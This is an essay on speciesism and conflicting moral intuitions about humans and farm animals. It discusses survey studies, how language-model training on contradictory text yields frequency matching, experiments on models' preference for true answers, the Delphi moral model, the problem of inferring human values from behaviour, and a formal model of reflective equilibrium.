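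A view similar to Kagan's assigns each individual the status that is normal for its species. Singer objects in *Why Speciesism is Wrong* (2016) that defenders of natural law ethics have long held this view and that philosophers have already criticized it at length. James Rachels gave the counterexample of a chimpanzee that learned to read and write. If we should treat individuals according to what is normal for their species, this chimpanzee could not go to university.

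Kagan is not confident that modal personism is defensible, and Hopster (2019), in *The Speciesism Debate*, says the exchange between Kagan and Singer can look like a stalemate. However, there is evidence against modal personism as an account of what most people believe. Kahane and Caviola describe a study of 103 people, some of whom judged whether it was right to kill ten chimpanzees to save a hundred. The others judged the same choice about humans so severely impaired that their capacities were lower than those of chimpanzees. People thought it more wrong to kill the humans. The averages and spreads in the paper can't all be correct if the study used the same seven-point scale as similar studies, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Later work found that the typical abilities of the human species did not explain the humans' higher status either. These results fit the view that ordinary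 practice is speciesist, which Jaquet (2025), in *Ours Is a Speciesist World, Really*, calls common among animal ethicists.

### One morality for people and another for animals

In 1974 Robert Nozick described, without endorsing, a view with the slogan "Kantianism for people, utilitarianism for animals". It holds that people have rights that others must respect even when violating them would do more good, while for animals the right choice is whichever has the best results overall. On this view, one may kill a rabbit to save five rabbits but not a person to save five people.

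Whether the hybrid view removes the contradiction depends on who counts as a person. If all humans count, Tom has rights because of his species, and claim 1 is false. If only rational, self-conscious beings count, Tom belongs with the animals, and claim 3 needs some other defense. Claim 4 is also in doubt. Judith Jarvis Thomson thought that killing a chicken for dinner infringes no claim of the chicken's, but if only results matter, the chicken's suffering and the life it loses must count too.

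Kagan and others have supposed that something like the hybrid view underlies common opinion. Kahane and Caviola summarize ten studies, with 4,662 participants, in which they and their colleagues tested this. In one, 918 people imagined a virus that would kill a hundred individuals unless researchers infected and killed ten healthy ones of the same species to develop a vaccine. On a scale from 1 (absolutely wrong) to 7 (absolutely right), they rated killing the ten 2.85 for humans, 4.33 for pandas and 4.85 for pigs. When asked how many lives would have to be saved to justify killing ten, 65% said that no number would be enough for humans. The figure was 39% for squirrels, 36% for dogs, 34% for pandas, 30% for chimpanzees and 25% for pigs.

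People who held the hybrid view would not object in principle to killing ten pigs to save a hundred. Many participants did object, so Kahane and Caviola conclude that people give animals the same kind of protection they give humans, only much weaker. The order of the animals is also hard to reconcile with the view that this protection depends on intelligence, because squirrels received more protection than chimpanzees, though the differences among animals were fairly small.

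Another study, of 603 people, included objects. Participants rated the sacrifice 3.28 for humans, 4.70 for dogs and pigs, and 5.83 for paintings and chairs. Kahane and Caviola infer that people extend very weak protections even to furniture. But some people may just avoid the end of the scale or dislike destroying things, in which case part of their reluctance to sacrifice pigs may have nothing to do with protecting pigs. It is harder to explain in this way why animals scored more than a point below objects. A further study of 124 people separated the wish to save the many from the reluctance to harm the few. The wish was about as strong for animals as for humans, but the reluctance was much weaker for animals.

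The hybrid view may still describe some people well. When the researchers dropped the vaccine story and asked directly, 80% said it was right to kill ten pigs to save a hundred pigs, while 51% said the same about humans. Kahane and Caviola accept that individuals vary considerably and that their graded view fits the average better than it fits every individual. The graded view doesn't resolve the contradiction either, because someone who holds it still needs a reason to protect Tom more strongly than the pig.

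### Five rules and the cases that separate them

Each way of resolving the apparent contradiction leaves a rule that someone could apply to other cases. Singer's rule gives equal weight to equal suffering, Savulescu's ranks beings by their capacities, and Williams's argument supports giving priority to one's own species.

A capacity threshold can remove the contradiction, but how it does so depends on where the threshold is set. If pigs meet it, claim 4 is false. If they don't, neither does Tom, and he loses his full protection unless capacities he might have had also count. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong find it suspiciously self-serving to set a threshold that humans barely meet and no other animal does, and then to deny that there could be a higher one that humans don't meet.

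A person could also manage without a general principle. Caviola observes in a blog post that we name some animals and take them to the doctor, while we use others as food or experimental subjects. Someone might learn this as a list of separate rules: look after pets, keep livestock in decent conditions until slaughter, and never kill people for food. The list includes nothing like claim 1, so it contains no contradiction. It is easy to follow and covers nearly every situation most people meet, though it may look unprincipled.

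We need less familiar cases to tell the rules apart. In the first, a chimpanzee is more capable than a particular human, such as Tom. In the second, farmers have begun to raise the unknown animal from the sea floor, and biologists then discover that it is highly intelligent. In the third, engineers build an AI system more capable than any human.

| Rule | Chimpanzee more capable than a given human | Newly farmed species found to be intelligent | AI more capable than any human |
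|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for equal suffering | Equal pain counts equally, and greater ability adds no weight | Its suffering already counted, so intelligence matters only if it affects how much the animal suffers or loses | Counts only if it can suffer, and then equally for equal suffering |
| Capacity ranking | Chimpanzee matters more | Rises above less intelligent livestock, and above some humans if it is more capable than they are | Matters more than any human |
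| Capacity threshold | Equal if both are above the line; chimpanzee matters more if only it is | Matters as much as a human if it is above the line | Matters as much as a human above the line, and no more |
| Priority for one's own species | Human comes first | Humans still come first, though it may gain on other animals | Humans come first, at least when humans are choosing |
| Separate rules for pets, livestock and people | Human has a person's protection; the chimpanzee's treatment depends on whether it is in a zoo, a laboratory or a home | Livestock rules apply because it is on a farm | No rule applies until someone decides what kind of thing it is |

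Some of these verdicts depend on details that the rules leave open, such as which capacity counts. An AI system might reason better than any human and feel nothing, so it would rank at the top by reasoning and at the bottom by feeling. The rule of equal weight leaves a similar gap, because nobody has an agreed way to compare a chimpanzee's pain with a human's, let alone an AI's.

The answers for the newly farmed species also show how the list differs from a rule about capacities. Someone using the list would treat the animal the same after learning that it was intelligent. People in Piazza and Loughnan's experiments reacted in much the same way to learning that pigs are intelligent.

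The four claims therefore do contradict one another, but there are several ways to resolve the contradiction, and the resulting rules agree about most familiar cases. All five rules forbid killing an ordinary adult for food, and none gives anyone a reason to let a dog starve. The large exception is pork. Equal weight condemns factory farming, but each of the other four rules can permit it if the weights are low enough or the line is high enough. A person who eats pork, loves their dog and would never harm Tom could be following priority for humans or the separate list, and would probably have no occasion to find out which until they encountered a new kind of being.

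## What training on contradictory text teaches a model

A hypothetical collection of 1,000 passages about pigs contains 900 recipes and farm reports, all of which treat killing pigs as routine. The other 100 passages are ethics essays, of which 80 condemn killing pigs for food and 20 defend it.

In pretraining, the model gets a penalty that depends on how much probability it gave to the text that actually came next. If that probability was q, the penalty is −log₂ q, measured in bits. It is zero for a fully confident correct prediction and grows without limit as q approaches zero. Suppose each passage must at some point either condemn the killing or accept it, and a fraction p of the passages condemn it. A model that predicts condemnation with probability q then has an average penalty of

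−p log₂ q − (1 − p) log₂(1 − q).

This is smallest when q = p, so the model does best by predicting condemnation as often as it appears in the text, which is called frequency matching.

The same reasoning applies within each kind of passage. In an essay, the best prediction is 80/100, or 0.8. In a recipe or farm report it is close to 0. If nothing in the context shows what kind of passage this is, the best prediction is 80/1,000, or 0.08. Three ways of predicting the collection compare as follows:

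| Strategy | Chance of condemning in an essay | Chance of condemning in a recipe or farm report | Average penalty (bits per passage) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the frequencies in each kind of passage | 0.8 | near 0 | 0.07 |
| Ignore the kind of passage and match the overall frequency | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Condemn everywhere as often as the essays do | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.16 |

The third model always objects to killing pigs, and it has by far the highest penalty. The first has the lowest because it uses genre to choose between the two contradictory views. Training pushes a model toward the first strategy, which is to keep both views and learn when each one appears.

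Real prompts nearly always contain some cue about the kind of text they come from. "Is it wrong to eat pork?" looks like the start of an essay, and "How long should pork shoulder rest?" looks like part of a recipe. Someone who tested the first model only with moral questions like the one about eating pork would conclude that it opposed killing pigs. They would be even more confident if the model always gave its most likely answer, because a 0.8 probability of condemning the practice would then mean condemning it every time.

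These frequencies don't determine how the model will answer questions about the unknown animal from the sea floor. The total penalty adds one term for each passage, and no passage mentions the animal, so any of the five rules for treating animals and humans could produce the same total. The model will still give some answer, because the parameters that produce its answers about pigs also produce its answers about everything else. That answer might depend on whether the user calls the animal "livestock" or "a newly discovered species", but we can't work this out from the penalty.

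### When right and wrong answers are equally common

Frequency matching describes a model that fits its training text perfectly. Real models fit it imperfectly, perhaps in ways that favor true statements. Correct answers to mathematics problems all follow from the same rules, while mistakes can vary in many ways, so correct answers might be easier to learn. If so, a model could give correct answers more often than wrong ones even when its training text contains equal numbers of each.

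In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested this by training models from scratch on 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The main models were tiny by current standards, with 3.5 million to 86 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

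Researchers usually test for a preference by checking whether a model gives the correct answer more probability than one particular wrong answer. This can mislead. Suppose the wrong answer could take ten forms and the model simply matches frequencies. It gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and spreads the other 0.5 over ten wrong answers, at 0.05 each. The correct answer beats every rival by ten to one, although the model has no preference for being right. Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the wrong answers that the error generator could produce:

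share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + P(wrong₁) + P(wrong₂) + …]

A model that only matches frequencies has a share of 50%, however many forms the error can take.

When the errors were random, the correct answer's share of the probability was 59.0% in the largest of these models. The usual comparison would have suggested a much stronger preference, since the correct answer scored higher than the single wrong answer in the text for 87.4% of problems. In the smaller models, the correct answer's share was below 50%, partly because they assigned probability to strings that never occurred in their training text.

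Krestnikov also trained models on text in which the errors followed one consistent false rule for each type of problem. The models learned the false rule about as well as the true one. The correct answer's share ranged from 43.5% to 48.8% across the four model sizes. The wrong answers were a little shorter on average, and shorter strings tend to get more probability, which may explain part of the gap from 50%. Among problems where both answers had the same length, the correct answer's share was 46.7% to 49.3%.

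The models also favored the majority answer. When 60% of the solutions used the consistent false rule, the model preferred the false answer in 72% of pairs, and when 80% did, that rose to 90%. Random errors had less influence, even when they outnumbered correct solutions. With four different random errors for every correct solution, the correct answer would have got 20% if the model had matched frequencies, but it got 36.1%.

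A further experiment changed only how predictable the errors were. In one version, the wrong answer that appeared with a problem was random. In another, it depended on the last digit of one of the numbers in the problem, so a model could learn to predict it. This digit is a limited selector because it determines which wrong answer might appear but not whether one will appear. In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct answer's share fell from about 55% to about 43%. When the selector depended on two or three digits and was harder to learn, the share was just under 50%.

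The correct answer was still more likely than the wrong answer that the digit selected. In the 474-million-parameter model, it received 65.1% of the two answers' combined probability. Krestnikov's saved results can't show whether the models moved toward the false answers or only became less sure of the correct one.

The paper's title comes from Krestnikov's original explanation, that models prefer whatever they can compress. One short rule covers all the correct answers, while random errors have to be stored one by one. If so, making a false system more complicated should make models favor the truth more strongly. Krestnikov first tested this with several false rules at once. Going from one rule to two raised the correct answer's win rate in pairs from 47% to 79%, but its share stayed at about 48%. A second experiment used a single false rule that relied on a table of between 1 and 64 stored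 numbers. The share fell slightly as the table grew, from 55.6% to 51.3%. Krestnikov no longer claims to have measured a preference for compression and now treats the idea as the motivation for the work. The 55.6% is also an exception to the main result, because the correct answer had an advantage even over a rule with one stored number, which is as consistent as a rule can be. Nobody knows which features of a false rule determine whether a model favors the correct answer over it.

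### From mathematics to morals

No one has run these experiments on moral text, so what follows is inference. The way people write about farm animals is highly predictable. They describe pigs being slaughtered and dogs being taken to the vet, and words like "pork" and "livestock" indicate which treatment to expect. A model could easily learn to use species labels and genre to predict the treatment. The routine treatment of pigs therefore resembles Krestnikov's consistent false rule, which the models did not filter out, more than it resembles random errors. If the parallel holds, a model could learn both the principle that suffering matters and the practice of ignoring it in farm animals, and nothing in pretraining would push it to give up either.

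Genre is a stronger cue than Krestnikov's digit because it largely predicts whether condemnation will appear at all, while the digit only narrowed down the wrong answers. The main reason to think that models keep the contradiction is therefore the arithmetic of the pig passages. The experiments add evidence that real networks have no strong tendency to override that arithmetic in favor of the truth.

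The biggest difference from mathematics is that ethics has no answer key. Krestnikov could check every solution with algebra software and label it right or wrong. With the pig passages, a vegetarian would label the recipes as the errors, while a defender of farming would label 80 of the essays that way. We also have no reason to expect any pull toward predictable answers to favor the essays. Philosophers who condemn pig farming disagree about why, and often about fish and insects too, whereas the recipes all treat the pig in the same way. People who defend eating meat give varied reasons but reach the same conclusion. A model that favored the more regular side might well favor pig farming.

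The models people use are also far larger than Krestnikov's and learn from much more varied text, and developers fine-tune them afterward. Krestnikov makes no claims about them. But the result for consistent false rules did hold in ordinary prose. When half the training text consisted of encyclopedia paragraphs with "Japan" replacing every "France" and "Tokyo" replacing every "Paris", small models preferred the true paragraph in only 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs, about what guessing would give.

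### Delphi and the judgments of a crowd

Delphi, from 2021, is an early example of a model trained on explicit moral judgments. Jiang and colleagues built it by fine-tuning an 11-billion-parameter language model on their 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments. Given a short description of an action, it produced a verdict such as "it's rude" and a label of good, bad or discretionary. It matched the crowd's judgment on 92.8% of new cases from the same collection. GPT-3 scored 60.2% when given no examples and 82.8% when given thirty.

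Delphi could respond to small changes in a situation. It called killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. But some irrelevant changes also affected its verdicts. It disapproved of killing a bear and of killing a cute bear, but not of killing an ugly one. It called practicing the drums okay at 12:00 and 12:15 but rude at 12:30. It accepted genocide "if it creates jobs". In these cases, a phrase that usually accompanies good or harmless actions seems to have changed the verdict, as a selector would.

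Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi on human rights with statements such as "poor people have the right to own property", substituting 213 social groups for "poor people". Delphi failed to agree with 1.3% of the statements. When they changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the figure fell to 0.2%. A claim that people have a right can describe the world as it is or as it ought to be, and adding "should" removes the ambiguity. Models are trained on a lot of text with this ambiguity, because people often use the same words to describe what is normal and what is right.

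In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) tested whether Delphi had learned general principles from the individual cases it was trained on. They adapted questionnaires that psychologists use on people and put each item to Delphi in several wordings. Delphi gave most weight to personal autonomy, care and fairness, and less to loyalty and authority. It agreed with every item saying that everyone's welfare counts equally, and with none saying that a greater good can justify harming someone. Young, educated, liberal Americans tend to answer similarly, and as far as anyone knows, many of the crowd workers who supplied the judgments fit that description.

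Delphi learned something broader than a list of verdicts, but its verdicts did not always follow from it. In the questionnaire, Delphi rejected harming people for the greater good, but then it approved of pulling a switch to send a runaway streetcar toward one worker instead of five. It disapproved of pushing a man off a bridge to stop the streetcar, and of sacrificing one person for several in eight other cases. Many people also treat the switch and the bridge differently, so Delphi may have learned a human pattern that the questionnaire was too simple to capture.

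Fraser and colleagues also gave Delphi a story in which a family's dog dies in a road accident and the family cooks and eats it. In the original psychological research, people who based their ethics on autonomy and harm usually didn't condemn this, since nobody gets hurt. Delphi's questionnaire answers suggested a similar ethics, but it labeled eating the dog as wrong. It may have learned a separate rule about dogs, or it may have labeled anything odd as wrong. The second explanation has some support, because Delphi also labeled putting ketchup on a Caesar salad as wrong. Testing the same story with a pet pig and a farm pig would help to distinguish the two explanations.

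Part of the inconsistency could come from how people prepared the data. When crowd workers disagree, researchers often keep only the majority's answer, which can produce the same kind of inconsistency as the three authors writing about fish. Fraser and colleagues add that this practice hides minority views. An early version of Delphi labeled abortion murder and a later one labeled it acceptable, and users saw no sign in either verdict that many people disagreed. For a revised model, Jiang and colleagues kept conflicting answers from different workers in part of the training data. This preserves the disagreement, but training a model to predict those answers again pushes it to match their frequencies.

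Delphi learned from what people said about actions. Jiang and colleagues listed as an open question how often people say one thing and do another, and how to correct for it. This question matters more for models that also learn from records of what people do, such as recipes and farm reports.

### Whether conduct shows a value or a lapse

The shopper who judges factory farming to be wrong and buys the cheap chicken anyway may care more about the price than about the birds, whatever she says. Or she may care more about the birds and give in at the supermarket. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no amount of information about her behavior can settle which is true unless we also make assumptions that her behavior cannot supply.

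They divide a person into two parts. A reward function R gives a number to each action in each situation, according to how much the person values it. A planner p turns those values into behavior, and it includes the person's reasoning along with their biases, mistakes and weaknesses. Together these produce the policy π, a complete account of what the person would do in every situation:

p(R) = π

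An observer can at best learn π. The trouble is that for any policy and any reward function at all, some planner connects them. The proof takes one line: choose the planner that ignores R and always produces π. The shopper's behavior is therefore compatible with her valuing anything whatsoever, provided she is bad enough at pursuing it. At least five explanations fit her perfectly:

| Explanation | What she values | How she chooses |
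|---|---|---|
| Value | A low price above the birds' welfare | Takes the option she values most |
| Lapse | The birds' welfare above a low price | Gives in when she sees the price |
| No values | Nothing | Follows her habits regardless |
| Habit as value | Doing exactly what she does | Takes the option she values most |
| Reversed | Avoiding exactly what she does | Always takes the option she values least |

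More observation doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what the shopper would do in every situation. Suppose she buys free-range chicken whenever it costs the same as other chicken. This fits both the lapse explanation, because equal prices remove the temptation, and the value explanation, because someone can care a little about birds and more about money.

The last three explanations are silly, but preferring the simplest explanation that fits doesn't rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any explanation that fits can generate π, by applying its planner to its reward function, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for π. Each silly explanation, such as "do π, and value nothing", adds only a few instructions to that program, so it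 is among the simplest available.

Simplicity also can't tell a person's values from their exact opposite. Take any explanation (p, R) that fits, and reverse both parts. Define the reversed planner −p as the one that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

One explanation of the shopper's behavior is that she wants the birds to do well but is weak-willed. Another is that she wants them to suffer but is bad at bringing it about. Reversing both parts of the first explanation to get the second takes a few extra instructions at most, so the two are about equally simple.

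One step of the argument is a conjecture that Armstrong and Mindermann say they can't prove. They think a sensible explanation of a person would be much longer than the silly ones, because it has to record how strong each bias is and which choices count as mistakes. But if people really do have values and pursue them imperfectly, a sensible explanation could be long and still be the shortest way to generate their behavior. The silly explanations would then be slightly longer, and a strict preference for simplicity might favor the sensible one. The same worry seems to apply to physics, where someone could replace the laws of nature with a list of everything that happens, and most scientists still trust simplicity there. This objection is fair, but the choice between values and their opposites would then depend on a difference of a few instructions.

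A language model can still predict people despite the theorem. It can predict the shopper's receipts and her complaints about factory farms without identifying which of them reflects her values. The problem arises when a model has to act on what people value, as a shopping assistant or a policy adviser would.

People write about their values at great length, but Armstrong (2020) argues in *Learning human preferences* that adding everything ever written does not change the result. Writing is also behavior, and a simple explanation of it is that people write whatever serves their purposes, as a dishonest politician does. The shopper may have complained about factory farms because she values animal welfare, or because her friends would approve. Her words are evidence about her values only if we already assume that people usually mean what they say.

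### What assumptions could settle it

People interpret one another all the time, so they must be relying on assumptions of this kind. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) gives a small example. Volunteers saw a person take a surprising route to get food and wrote down why they thought it had happened. Most explanations fell into a few types, such as that the person didn't know a donut store was open, liked some food better, or gave in to temptation. A computer model could represent nearly all of these because its designers had allowed for false beliefs and changing preferences.

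Philosophers have suggested similar explanations for eating meat. Elisa Aaltola's term "omnivore's akrasia", discussed in *The Meat Paradox, Omnivore's Akrasia, and Animal Ethics*, refers to eating animals while believing it is wrong. Akrasia is the Greek word for acting against one's better judgment. Pickett (2021), in *Veganism, Moral Motivation and False Consciousness*, uses the philosopher Donald Davidson's definition, under which a person acts akratically if they intentionally do one thing while believing they could do another and judging that the other would be better, all things considered. The shopper fits this definition, but the many people who think eating meat is fine do not, because they aren't acting against their own judgment.

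Pickett therefore prefers to explain most meat eating by false consciousness, a distorted way of thinking that people share with those around them. On this view, people have mistaken beliefs about animals and act on them without any weakness of will. The small changes in how people rate the minds of animals they are about to eat fit this view to some extent. But calling the beliefs distorted assumes that animals deserve more concern than most people give them, which a defender of farming would dispute.

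People's conduct can reflect their values better than their stated principles do. Pickett gives the example of Huckleberry Finn, who sincerely believes he ought to turn in his friend Jim, an escaped slave, but can't bring himself to do it. By Davidson's definition, Huck fails to act on his better judgment, yet nearly every modern reader thinks his sympathy was right and his judgment was wrong. A system that inferred Huck's values from his stated principles rather than his conduct would conclude that he needed help turning Jim in.

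*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives examples of assumptions that developers could add, such as that a person who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, or that "moral values are more important than taste-based preferences". Under the second assumption, if someone eats bacon for its taste while believing it is wrong, eating it would count as a lapse. This assumption would not help with people who see nothing wrong with eating bacon, and it is itself a moral claim that someone has to choose. Gorman and Armstrong think a full list of such assumptions would be far too long to write by hand.

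They also show in a simulation why the distinction matters. A program recommended videos to 150 simulated users, each with real preferences and weaknesses, such as a susceptibility to cliffhangers. When the program had data on both and picked whatever the user was most likely to finish, users finished about 77% of the videos but would have been better off doing something else. When it picked what they would most enjoy, they finished only about 46% but were better off. The researchers could measure this because they had decided in advance which traits were preferences and which were weaknesses, information nobody has about the shopper.

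Another approach is to assume less and learn the rest from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this with simulated agents that moved around a grid toward rewards, some of them with human-like biases. One agent set out for a large reward but stopped at a small one on the way, much as the shopper might set out to buy free-range eggs and come home with the cheap ones. The researchers assumed that an agent plans the same way across similar tasks, and either that it is fairly good at getting what it wants or that its goals are known in some of the tasks. Learning the biases could work better than assuming the wrong ones, but the neural network used to learn them introduced errors that outweighed the benefit.

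Comparing what people do with what they approve of may work better. Sammy Martin, commenting on Armstrong's post, suggested that when the two differ, bias is often the cause, because people tend to be more careful about what they approve of than about what they do. This comparison seems promising for the shopper, whose approval and conduct plainly differ. It would go wrong with Huck, because he disapproves of the best thing he does.

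Another way to learn what a person wants is to look at how they reach a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls a bet in a poker game against Bob. She may be trying to win his money, or she may want to flatter him by losing. She makes the same decision either way, but in one case she calculates the odds from the cards and in the other she studies Bob's face. Someone who could follow those steps might be able to tell what she wants, if they knew what each part of her thinking represented. A language model sees only what a person wrote, so it can't check the steps behind it.

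Armstrong describes how things could still turn out well. If developers label a few clear examples of values and biases, a system might learn the difference and then make good use of everything people have written on the subject, from psychology papers to novels. But values and biases might be too entangled in the brain for a few examples to separate them. Some moral feelings about purity, for instance, seem to reuse the machinery of disgust. Current language models can discuss temptation and regret fluently, which is some evidence for the hopeful version. They can probably reproduce the judgments people make about each other in ordinary cases, such as that a dieter who eats a whole cake has slipped.

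Meat eating is harder because people disagree about whether it is wrong. A developer who assumes that moral values outrank tastes will conclude that the shopper's cheap chicken is a lapse. One who assumes, as Shah and colleagues did in some of their tests, that people are fairly good at getting what they want will conclude from her twenty years of weekly purchases that she values the low price more. Everything she has said or bought is consistent with both conclusions.

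## Reflective equilibrium as a way to resolve contradictions

When a moral principle conflicts with a judgment about a particular case, either could be mistaken. Nelson Goodman saw the same problem in logic. People defend an inference by citing a rule that allows it, yet they trust the rule because it yields inferences they already accept. Goodman thought this circularity was harmless if people adjusted rules and inferences to each other until they agreed. John Rawls brought the idea into ethics in 1971 and named the end result reflective equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, this method is now the dominant one in moral and political philosophy.

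Someone may think the majority should always decide, yet be sure that no majority should be allowed to ban a religion. Rawls would have them limit the principle of majority rule. In other conflicts, they would have to change their judgment about the specific case, even if it seemed certain at first.

Rawls wanted people to begin with their considered judgments, the ones they make when they are well informed, calm and have nothing to gain or lose from the answer. He also left out judgments that people make with hesitation. The philosopher Joseph Raz objected that low confidence is no reason to dismiss a judgment before reflection has begun. The encyclopedia's example is someone on the far right who feels some pull toward equality but has little confidence in it. Leaving that judgment out might remove the one thing that could have changed their mind. A meat eater's slight unease about pigs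 could be a similar case.

### Narrow and wide equilibrium

In a narrow equilibrium, a person finds principles that fit their initial judgments, with only small corrections to those judgments. Someone could make their prejudices consistent in this way without ever questioning them. Rawls and the philosopher Norman Daniels preferred a wide equilibrium, in which the person also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories from fields such as psychology and economics. Nobody could consider every principle and argument. Rawls compared his theory of justice with only a few familiar rivals and said that this moved him closer to that ideal.

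A background theory helps justify a moral judgment only if it has independent support. Suppose a farmer thinks it is fine to kill pigs and defends this with the theory that pigs are barely conscious. If he believes the theory only because killing pigs would otherwise be wrong, it adds no support to his view. Daniels therefore added an independence constraint, which requires background theories to rest at least partly on something other than the judgments they support. The farmer would meet this constraint if he had accepted the theory because of experiments on how pigs respond to pain.

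### A version that a computer can run

Critics have long complained that descriptions of reflective equilibrium are too vague to apply. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) responded with a formal model. It represents a topic as a fixed list of sentences and the logical links between them. A person's commitments are the sentences they accept, and these can conflict as long as the person does not accept both a sentence and its direct denial. The person's theory is a set of principles from the same list and must be fully consistent.

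The model rates each combination of commitments and theory in three ways:

- Account is how well the theory matches the commitments. It falls when the theory contradicts a commitment, fails to imply one, or implies something the person has not accepted.
- Systematicity is higher when fewer principles have more consequences.
- Faithfulness falls when the person abandons commitments they started with. Adding new ones costs nothing.

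These pull against each other, because a theory with more principles can usually match more commitments. Beisbart and colleagues combine them in a weighted sum, and in their main examples the weights were

score = 0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness.

The program chooses the theory that scores best with the current commitments. It then chooses the commitments that score best with that theory, and repeats the two steps until neither changes anything. No step can lower the score and the number of possible combinations is finite, so the process always stops. It can stop before reaching the best possible score, because each step revises only the theory or only the commitments. In 500 runs with random starting commitments, it reached the best possible score 95% of the time. When the weights varied instead, it did so 88% of the time.

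In one example, a single principle implied three of the four starting commitments and contradicted the fourth. The program resolved the contradiction by adopting the principle and dropping the fourth commitment. In another example, two rival principles each implied three of the five starting commitments. The two end states scored equally well, and a random choice during the run decided which one the program reached.

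### Running Tom and the pig through the model

The contradiction between protecting Tom and eating pork can go through a small version of this procedure. Suppose that Tom, pigs, cows and dogs all have the same mental capacities, and treat this as a background fact. Anna starts with five claims. She believes that capacities and not species decide how one may treat a being. She also believes that killing Tom for food is wrong, killing pigs is fine, killing cows is fine and killing dogs is wrong. She considers four theories:

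| Theory | Number of rules | Claims Anna keeps | Claims Anna gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacities decide, and a pig has enough for protection | 1 | Capacities decide; Tom; dogs | Pigs; cows |
| Capacities decide, and a pig has too few for protection | 1 | Capacities decide; pigs; cows | Tom; dogs |
| Only humans have protection | 1 | Tom; pigs; cows | Capacities decide; dogs |
| Protect people, protect pets, use livestock | 3 | Tom; pigs; cows; dogs | Capacities decide |

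Beisbart and colleagues use more elaborate formulas, but rough ones are enough here. Let account be the share of Anna's current claims that her theory implies, systematicity be 1 divided by the number of rules, and faithfulness be the share of her five starting claims that she keeps. If she adopts any of the one-rule theories and revises her claims to match, her score is

0.35 × 1 + 0.55 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.96.

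She could also adopt the three separate rules, or adopt them and still refuse to give up any of her five claims. Her best choice depends on the weights:

| Weights for account, systematicity and faithfulness | Any one-rule theory | Three separate rules | Three separate rules, all five claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| 0.50, 0.10, 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
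| 0.35, 0.10, 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

With the weights from the paper, a single rule scores highest by a wide margin. With the second set, the separate rules score slightly higher because they keep one more of Anna's starting claims. With the third, she does best by keeping all five claims, including the contradiction. Beisbart and colleagues would not call this a reflective equilibrium, because they require the commitments and the theory to be consistent with each other, but it may describe quite well the way many people live.

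The three one-rule theories tie, so the choice between them depends on Anna's other beliefs. Horses have the same capacities as pigs, so if she also starts out thinking that it is wrong to kill horses for food, the first theory keeps four of her six claims and the other two keep three. She therefore gives up pork and beef. If she instead starts out thinking that killing sheep is fine and that killing Superman would be wrong, the second theory keeps five of her seven claims and the other two keep four, so she concludes that it is fine to kill Tom.

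Hardly anyone would accept that conclusion. People are much surer about Tom than about sheep, but this scoring gives every claim the same weight. The published model does the same, though Beisbart and colleagues say it would be easy to add weights for how firmly a person holds each commitment.

Another problem with counting rules is that two rules can be combined and counted as one. "Only humans and pets have protection" looks like such a combination, much as "grue" combines green and blue. It keeps four of Anna's original claims, and with the paper's weights it would score 0.98, more than anything in the table. Beisbart and colleagues suggest leaving complicated principles off the list of sentences, but then somebody has to decide in advance which principles are simple enough.

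They also leave open who should set the weights. If each person chooses their own, the method will fit many of the ways people change their minds, but Anna could then pick whichever weights let her keep eating pork.

### Bad judgments at the start

Even a perfect fit between judgments and principles may be worth little if the initial judgments were bad. The philosopher Richard Brandt argued that the strength of a person's moral beliefs gives us no reason to think they are credible, and critics add that a coherent set of beliefs can still be fiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an extreme example from Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath. A person could be well informed, calm and disinterested, and still be confident that killing people at random is a duty. This would count as a considered judgment under Rawls's conditions. If the person then built a consistent morality around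 it, they would be in equilibrium, but few of us would call them justified. Kelly and McGrath conclude that people should start only from judgments they are justified in holding.

Defenders answer that the method is supposed to work out which judgments are justified, so nobody can sort them beforehand without assuming part of the answer. They compare the believer in random killing with a scientist who is firmly committed to creationism. The scientist may follow every procedure and still get unreasonable results, and we don't blame the scientific method. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a creationist's predictions can turn out false, but it is hard to say what observation would count against the belief that random killing is a duty. T. M. Scanlon, who defends the method more modestly, concedes much of what Kelly and McGrath wanted when he says that a person can search for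 equilibrium conscientiously and still not be justified in accepting the resulting principles.

Peter Singer doubts that we should rely on moral intuitions at all. Delphi's answers match those of many people, who approve of switching a runaway trolley toward one person to save five, but not of pushing someone off a footbridge to stop it. Singer thinks people judge the cases differently because humans evolved in conditions where they could kill each other at close quarters, while killing by switch has been possible for only a century or two. As a result, we react emotionally to the push much more than to the switch. He thinks this reaction should carry no weight, because the age of a method of killing makes no moral difference.

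A supporter of wide equilibrium can accept all of this by treating Singer's evolutionary explanation as a background theory that counts against the intuition about the footbridge. Singer finds this reply exasperating, because a method that can accommodate every criticism seems to him "close to vacuous". Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, reply that the method rules out treating any starting point as beyond doubt, or any belief as justified before it fits with the rest. They also note that Singer relies on intuitions too, since he describes some basic moral principles as "rational intuitions".

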